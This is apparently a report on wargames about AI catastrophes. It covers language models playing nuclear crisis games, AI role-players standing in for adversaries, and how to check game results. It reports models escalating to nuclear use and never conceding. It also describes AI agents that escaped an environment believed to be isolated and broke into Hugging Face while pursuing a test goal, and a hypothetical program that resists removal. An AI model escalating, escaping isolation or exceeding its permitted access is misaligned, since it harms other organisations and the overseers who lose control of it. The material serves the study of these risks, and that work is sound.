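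The CIA has worked with Snow Globe's developers at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, published in a CIA journal in December 2025, describes a game they held that April. Six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis with help from AI assistants, whose personas included a pacifist, an aggressor and a tactician. Three-quarters of participants said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Some people probably did not answer the survey, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The article lists repeated, fully automated games among the software's abilities but gives no results from any. AI advice of the kind used in the April game could widen the range of moves in an exploratory game without replacing the players.

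In earlier tests, the CIA and In-Q-Tel team found that one small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards negotiation even when that did not fit its persona. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two 2024 studies that found the opposite tendency. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

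### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models play 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from what it had announced. It picked the action from 30 descriptions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. A random accident could push a nuclear action further than the model intended.

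At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing.

The rules rewarded escalation. Each option had a number that the models could not see, and the side that chose the option with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, backing down would drive allies away, and in another the side that struck first would probably survive.

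The missing concessions are therefore weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The models made roughly 650 choices and never conceded. If the choices had been independent, that would put the concession rate below half a per cent. But they came from three models in 21 connected stories, under one scoring rule that penalized concessions.

The rules do not fully explain the models' behavior, which differed under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six open-ended games but in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne reads this as a warning that a model can seem restrained under one framing and become aggressive under another. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that contained them, which included a threatened first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Playing the same story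 with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games like these provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour behind real conflicts. They trace AI escalation to training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. Dustin League and William Dawson replied in War on the Rocks in September 2026, after running the border-dispute game in which models used nuclear weapons only when one side had an explicit goal. They suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives instead.

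They admit that "just a few runs each" of three versions cannot show which of the two explanations is right. If each version had only three runs, and all three runs of one version escalated while none of another did, randomly reassigning the six results between those two versions would reproduce that exact split one time in twenty. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also began without set goals and let players write their own moves, and they do not know which difference mattered. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study of models in military decisions, cites another possibility: highly abstract, computer-assisted games may make escalation more likely because they hide its human and ethical consequences.

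Automated games make it practical to separate some of these explanations. Designers could play one crisis with and without a set goal, and with either a menu or free moves, which makes four versions. Playing each version 20 times with each of three models would take 240 games. If escalation depended on the goal in all three models, the goal would be the better explanation. If it depended on the menu, Payne's list of options would deserve more attention, since ten of its 30 entries involve nuclear weapons.

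Running the same model more times would not help. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight a hundred times. Like the facilitator with whom a path never develops, a model excludes some paths, but in the model's case nobody can tell which ones from its runs alone. Using several models is better, but they may share a bias if they learned from similar texts, so somebody still has to compare them with people.

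### Stand-ins for people, and for the AI

Model players are most appealing for roles that designers struggle to fill. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that it is hard to get a general to give up a day for a game, and harder still to get a Chinese or Russian citizen with government connections. None of the in-person games of Intelligence Rising took place in China, so a model given Chinese policy documents might add something.

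A test of this idea in November 2025 had mixed results. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes how defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI system that played Russia in an Arctic crisis. The AI put coherent pressure on them through economic coercion and actions that Russia could deny, but the institute found it weak at portraying leaders' psychology, strategic culture and friction between institutions. That last weakness is serious for exploration because much of the structure in the payments crisis lies in which institutions delay others, and a model that plays a government as a single actor without internal friction would leave that out.

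The escaped agent is a more natural role for a language model, because for that role the designers do want data about language models. A model told to play a rogue AI might scheme only because scheming fits the role, as human players do. The designers would learn more by giving the model the agent's ordinary task, tools and limited view of events, without naming the role. The agent's behaviour would still depend on which model they chose, so they should try several.

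### Searching for paths and testing rules

Automated runs are most useful for finding paths that nobody had considered. People can check each step of a path, so it doesn't matter whether it came from a person or a model. Suppose in one of 300 automated runs of the payments game, the hosting firm sells a copy of its odd customer's disk to the foreign government. A lawyer can say whether the firm could do this, and a human group can play on from there. If the path never appeared, the designers would have learned little from its absence, because models may leave out things an anxious official would do.

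Reading the runs would take longer than producing them. Payne's 21 games generated about 780,000 words of reasoning. At that rate, 300 games would produce 11 million words, which would take one person more than 700 hours to read. Designers would probably have another model code the notes and should then check a random sample by hand, including some runs in which the model found nothing of interest.

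Automated runs are also good for testing how much a result depends on the rules. The central bank could have two days before food deliveries stop in some runs and eight in others. The umpire could be strict or generous, and the last turn could come with or without a warning. A different model could act as umpire, so that players and umpire do not share blind spots. If the ministry accuses the foreign government early only when the umpire is generous, the designers know that the umpire's ruling needs evidence behind it.

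An automated result that stays the same in every version of the rules is less reassuring, because people may respond to rules that don't affect models. Payne's models reacted to a deadline in the story, but a two-minute limit on discussion puts no pressure on software that answers in seconds. Designers who can run only twelve sessions with human players could use most of them to test the rules that changed the automated results, and keep a few for time limits, fatigue and other pressures that only people feel.

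## Where do these games fail, and how can their results be checked?

A sceptic can object that these games produce only opinions, which designers could collect more cheaply with a questionnaire. Nobody has seen a national catastrophe caused by AI, so the designers have to assume what leads to what, and the players have no relevant experience with which to correct those assumptions.

### How much of the objection survives?

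People who write about games concede that designers supply most of the causal model. Paul Starr warned in The American Prospect (1994) that people might forget how much simulations depend on their underlying models. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, explains why some problems suffer more from this than others. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, borrows a scale of uncertainty from John Hanley. At one end, engineers know every element of a problem. Further along are problems where a navy can calculate where a submarine probably is, and conflicts whose result depends on the free choices of two opponents. An AI catastrophe without precedent belongs at the far end, where people understand important parts of the problem so poorly that they cannot say which kind of uncertainty they face.

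Rubel thinks a loosely structured problem calls for a loosely structured tool. He calls the knowledge that games yield "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and potential links between causes and effects, and somebody still has to judge whether they apply. But a shortage of better tools is a weak argument for using games. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, admits that such a general argument would equally support consulting fortune-tellers.

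Parson's better answer is that new problems usually enlarge or combine things people already know. In the payments crisis, central bankers know how settlement works, lawyers know what a hosting contract forbids, and police officers know how evidence gets lost. Only the intruding program is unfamiliar. Someone at the table can therefore correct many, but not all, of the links in the designers' model.

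Players can only make those corrections if the designers let them. Parson discusses this in a book chapter, "What Can You Learn from a Game?" (1996), quoted in the blog post *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (2007). According to the post, he finds complex games unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can repeat them under controlled conditions. He also doubts that they can teach decision makers the essence of a problem, which assumes the designers have already captured it. He sees more value in games that prompt new ideas or combine knowledge from several fields. In games meant to prompt ideas, participants have an "equality of standing" with the designers and may say that the game itself is wrong.

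Some of the players' complaints will be self-serving. Rubel notes that players tend to "fight the scenario", objecting to its story or rules as insurance against losing. A facilitator can ask what the player would replace the disputed premise with. If the central bank's player says a restore takes two hours instead of two days, the change makes the bank's task easier, so it needs outside confirmation. If the player says it takes a week, self-protection is a less likely explanation.

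Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, answer the complaint that players are inexperienced by arguing that a game gives them experience. Unlike someone reading a novel, a player has to act, explain the decision to others and take responsibility for what follows. They call this synthetic experience and expect it to help leaders even in a crisis that differs from the one in the game. Their evidence is thin. They cite an experiment in which students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first US president after reading an account that made his election sound uncertain, but concede that it "doesn't prove much".

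Synthetic experience is also more useful to players than to designers. It may teach an official to ask better questions under pressure, but it cannot show whether the program would survive a disconnection, because the white cell decides that outcome.

Games can reveal facts that anyone can check afterwards, as well as opinions. Parson retells a case from the economist Thomas Schelling about an exercise on a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. A military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, an acceptable substitute. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive.

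Rubel is harsher about events that produce only talk, which wargamers call BOGSATs ("Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table"). He would not give their results the same standing as a game's. He defines a wargame more narrowly than this report does, requiring that players' decisions affect the course of events. By that definition, the Robot Insurgency is closer to a structured discussion, because players get the same news in turn 2 whatever they recommended. Its lists of missing capabilities are leads from informed people and may well be right, but coming out of a game does not make them more credible.

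The objection still holds wherever nobody has experience of a causal link, such as whether a program would resist removal, or how the public would treat a government that had lost control of one. In those cases, the game's result is just the designers' assumption or a player's guess. Players may agree that a causal model is convincing, but their agreement doesn't test it. Some questions still can't be stated coherently, and Parson accepts that no method can usefully answer those.

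### Failures, signs and remedies

Professional wargamers have long studied their own failures. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* grew out of an extended discussion between CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, and the Naval War College. It includes failure lists by Rubel and by his colleague Stephen Downes-Martin. Five failures deserve particular attention in games about AI catastrophes.

Designers and players can share a blind spot. Perla and McGrady describe a "sanitary fantasy" in which nobody on one's own side misbehaves. An American game about the war in Iraq would obviously have included insurgents and alliances, but probably not American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, although this abuse changed how people in the Arab world saw the United States. Having a team play the enemy only partly solves this, because its members are also limited by their own view of the world.

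Analysts can look for blind spots by listing everything that went wrong in a run and who caused it. If the AI or a foreign state caused every problem, and nobody in the home country lied, ignored a warning or protected a budget, something is probably missing. OpenAI's failure to act on its own warnings before the Hugging Face break-in is the sort of event an AI company's staff might have left out of a scenario. Designers can ask someone who has investigated disasters to write one such failure into each run.

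People also impose familiar analogies on new problems. Smith and colleagues report that when players in the Robot Insurgency wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug, they used the critical infrastructure sectors that the Department of Homeland Security had defined. That is a reasonable start, and the players wanted more detail. But the list sorts infrastructure by sector, and an AI spreading through networks might exploit one piece of software that many sectors share.

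Facilitators can look for written reasons that depend on a comparison, such as "it is like a virus, so isolate the infected machines", then cross out the comparison and ask for the mechanism. Unlike a virus, a program might rent a new computer or read the quarantine order. Designers can also describe the same opening as sabotage to half the groups and as an accident to the other half. If the groups respond differently to identical facts, the label is affecting their decisions. Parson points out that real decision makers also draw overconfident lessons from vivid historical images.

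Sponsors can put pressure on a game during play. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, military players had to act very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts stood in for the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick, aggressive decisions. The players struck first and won decisively, and the official report praised networked "speed of command". Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the unrealistic national leadership invalidated that conclusion.

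Sponsors can also ignore a result. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the college repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need island bases on the way. The US Navy took many years to give up the idea of sailing there directly from Pearl Harbor.

Analysts can detect pressure by logging every intervention the controllers make and checking whether most interventions favour the sponsor's programme. They can also compare the notes with the final report to see which results it omits. Rubel recommends that institutions protect their game staff from dismissal over uncomfortable results, and that the head of the sponsoring organisation hear those results directly, before subordinates filter them. He considers contractors a risky alternative because they usually hope for another contract.

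Funding can also influence which questions researchers ask. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work partly with gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both longtime supporters of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Even if they don't, games on the same subject from institutions with different funders would be a useful check.

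People can mistake a game's memorable story for a forecast. In Dark Winter, a game played in June 2001, former governors and senior officials responded to a smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, so 10 patients would lead to 10,000 new cases in the third round of infection. If each infected only four, there would be 640. Nunn later told Congress that he had determined from the game that the country was unprepared, and other exercises applied some of the game's assumptions to different diseases. Perla and McGrady think the designers simply got the rate wrong, though the designers had worried that too low a rate would also mislead.

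If a figure from the scenario later appears as a finding, someone has mistaken an assumption for a result. Designers can publish the results together with the assumptions they wrote beside their rulings, and they can rerun the game with a lower rate to see when the players' decisions change. A reader frightened by a game would be sensible to ask for an outside opinion. In 1998, President Clinton was so alarmed by a novel about biological terrorism that he asked intelligence experts to assess its credibility.

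Readers can mistake a game's wish list for tested solutions. For example, nobody built or tried to defeat the shutdown switches in The Robot Insurgency. A recommendation that names a tool without saying when it would fail is probably still a wish. The analysts can rewrite it as a requirement, such as "identify the owner of an agent within 48 hours when one country withholds its logs". Engineers can then estimate what meeting the requirement would take, and another team can try to defeat it.

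Rubel describes a joint wargame that produced a more solid result. It showed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault in one scenario. Officials can compare that shortage with budgets and stocks, but they still have to decide what to buy.

### What happened when people could compare games with events

Kesten Green, whose role-play experiments Avin and colleagues cite, disguised past conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and an occupation of a museum by artists, so that participants would not recognise them. In results for six conflicts, published in 2002, people using their own judgement picked the actual decision 28 per cent of the time, and game theorists 37 per cent. When people played the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time.

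Green and his colleague J. Scott Armstrong later published results for nine conflicts. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. People who thought about each party's position without interacting scored between 31 and 33 per cent, while novices who played the parties and interacted scored 60 per cent. This is the best evidence against the claim that inexperienced players can contribute nothing, because the novices' interactions produced information that individual thought did not.

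The comparison has limits. Green knew how each conflict had ended when he described it, so he could include the facts that turned out to matter. None of the parties in these conflicts was an AI, and participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, which nobody can write in full for an AI catastrophe. The 2002 role-plays used 933 people to produce 158 forecasts, about six per forecast, so some of the advantage may come from combining several people's ideas.

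An average of 60 per cent can also hide large differences between conflicts. If role-play were right 85 per cent of the time in six of the nine conflicts and 10 per cent in the other three, the average would still be 60 per cent. If analysts then ran five role-plays of each conflict, a majority of the five would be right 97 per cent of the time in the first group and less than 1 per cent in the second. Repetition would make the analysts more confident in both groups, and without a known outcome they could not tell which group a conflict belonged to.

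Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost about $250 million, shows how a dispute over scripting can obscure a result. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, Red. He sent messages by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships as sunk. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up command in protest. US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, denied rigging it and said it needed to continue because thousands of troops were waiting to test other parts of the plan. It later acknowledged in its own report that the controllers had constrained Red until the ending was scripted.

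Restoring the ships was defensible, because an exercise that ended on its second day could not test what was planned for its second week. But once the controllers had restricted Red, Blue's eventual victory was no longer evidence that its methods worked. The early attack remained a useful warning, but it did not prove that a real fleet would lose, because someone still had to check whether the boats and missiles had realistic abilities in the simulation. The designers of an AI game can avoid this dispute by announcing a restart, keeping the result of the first part, and treating the second part as a different game with its own assumptions.

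People draw a similar lesson, perhaps wrongly, from the Japanese navy's wargame before the battle of Midway in 1942. Parson cites it as a rigged game that misled senior officers. In the best-known incident, the umpires restored a Japanese carrier that a lucky roll had sunk. Rubel defends that decision because high-level bombers had generally proved ineffective against ships. He thinks the real failure was that the planners seem to have ignored a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet. The plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another.

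Crimson Contagion more closely matched the events that followed. In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran this series of exercises with other federal agencies, 12 states and many local bodies. In the scenario, a new strain of influenza spread from China and was expected to kill 586,000 Americans. The department's draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, trouble with states' requests for supplies, and too little capacity to make protective equipment in the United States. All three problems appeared in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic in 2020.

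Other parts did not match. The real disease was not influenza, people without symptoms spread it widely, and a faulty government test delayed the search for cases in February 2020. Two of the scenario's figures were close to later events, but the designers had written both as assumptions, so these matches are not evidence of anything the players discovered. In the scenario, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days after doctors found the first American case, and in reality it took about 51. The scenario also assumed 586,000 American deaths, a number the official toll passed in May 2021.

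The findings about supplies and authority were more reliable because real officials had tried to use their real procedures. The designers could also draw on the long history of influenza pandemics, so Crimson Contagion is not evidence that games work without such a history. A correct warning also did not ensure a good response. Perla and McGrady similarly observe that a hurricane game the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina thirteen months later. A poor response can mean that players learned the wrong lesson from a game or that nobody acted on the right one. Analysts have to check which happened before they judge the game.

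### The Robot Insurgency and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about nine months after RAND reported on the Robot Insurgency game. Someone could easily present the incident as confirmation of the game.

| Feature | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | AI agents acting on nobody's orders | AI agents acting on nobody's orders |
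| Time until someone identified the source | About a week | Nine days |
| Who could analyse the agents | Mostly private companies, in the players' view | OpenAI, later with outside investigators |
| Harm | 26 deaths, with damage to power, water and factories | Intrusion into one company's systems |
| Motive | Unknown | Passing a test |
| Extent | Worldwide, and beyond anyone's control | A few days' activity that OpenAI could stop once it knew |
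| China's part | A suspect and a necessary partner | None in the published accounts |

The first three rows match and the other four do not. A writer who wanted the game to look prophetic could mention only the matches, and a critic could mention only the mismatches. Either could also choose whichever game best suited their case. RAND had nine scenarios in use by 2025. If each had a 10 per cent chance of resembling the next major incident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one resembling it would be 61 per cent.

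A match between the game and a real incident is informative only if it would have been surprising had the game been wrong. Suppose slow attribution had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the game's account of AI crises is right and a 70 per cent chance if it is wrong, since intruders of all kinds are hard to identify. Someone who gave the account even odds should raise their confidence from 50 to only 53 per cent. Now suppose a government had refused a rival's help because it suspected the rival of the attack, and this had a 40 per cent chance if the account is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. Confidence should then rise from 50 to 80 per cent. The game's most distinctive claim was that responses would conflict in this way, and the incident did not test it.

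The timing counts in the game's favour, because Smith and colleagues could not have fitted their findings to an event that had not happened. Hugging Face also cancelled exposed credentials before OpenAI had connected its own agents to the intrusion, which fits the players' idea of a "no-regret" response, but most competent security teams would have done the same. To make a fairer comparison with the next incident, RAND could publish a list now of the features it expects, with a probability for each, and ask people who have never played the game to write their own.

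### Checks that need no history

Designers can check a game's results without waiting for a catastrophe. Building on Bartels's advice to record expectations before play, they can list every dependency they expect the game to reveal and seal the list so that the facilitator cannot steer towards it. To find out whether playing added anything, they can also give the briefing to a comparison group of similar people, who spend the same two hours writing their own lists without playing. Suppose the players' notes contain 18 dependencies, of which the designers had predicted nine and the comparison group found five others. Playing may have helped reveal the remaining four, so outside experts can start with those. If several runs produced no such dependencies, the sceptic would be right about that game, and a questionnaire would have been enough.

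Another check is to have two teams design games about the same question without seeing each other's work. The teams should have different sponsors and use different scenarios and forms of adjudication. If the ministry turns out to be waiting for the AI company in both games, that result is less likely to come from one team's rules.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many dependencies both teams have missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 20 dependencies, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so they have missed about five. This assumes that the teams search independently and that all dependencies are equally easy to find. If both teams have read the same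 forecasts, they will find and miss the same ones, so the true number missing is probably higher.

Counting how often a result recurs is a poor substitute for independent designs. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a result more weight the more often it appeared across games. The same senior experts tended to attend successive games and repeat their comments, so their views gained unjustified weight. He also imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink, in one case because the umpires sank them on purpose to see how headquarters handled the reports. Someone who only counted the losses could wrongly conclude that the ship had a weakness. Rubel prefers to combine different findings, such as a flawed chain of command from one game and a shortage of weapons from another, into a fuller picture of the problem.

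Designers can also give critics the causal map itself and pay them for every arrow they refute. In the payments game, one arrow runs from the AI company's fear of blame to its silence. A critic might refute it by finding firms that kept quiet about faults even when the law protected them, or by showing that the company's contracts forced it to report within a day. The critics should include people who doubt that AI will cause catastrophes, since they have the most reason to look for errors.

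The designers then redraw the map without the broken arrows and check whether their advice changes. They may still conclude that the ministry should keep its own list of machines that run AI agents, in which case that advice did not depend on the broken arrows. If the case for a reporting law disappears, it depended on one contestable link.

Teams can test some of the surviving links directly. Rubel points out that in a game about command, players in separate cells really send reports and orders, even though the war is invented. Researchers can time those messages and repeat the test. In the payments crisis, two tests could be run without a theory of a rogue AI's goals. A drill could show how long a hosting firm takes to verify a request from a foreign ministry and switch off a machine with a harmless test program on it. Engineers could also restore a copied disk and see which traces survive.

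A link that works in a drill can still fail in a crisis. Suppose each employee at the hosting firm needs 40 minutes to handle a request. If 30 requests arrive at once and three people are on duty, the last one will be finished after 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. The organizers should therefore send the drill requests together, at night, and without warning the staff.

Links that involve the AI's own behaviour are harder to test safely. Nobody should release a program that resists removal to find out whether hosting firms can remove it. Researchers can study agents in an isolated environment instead, but the isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI mistakenly believed it was studying agents in an isolated environment.
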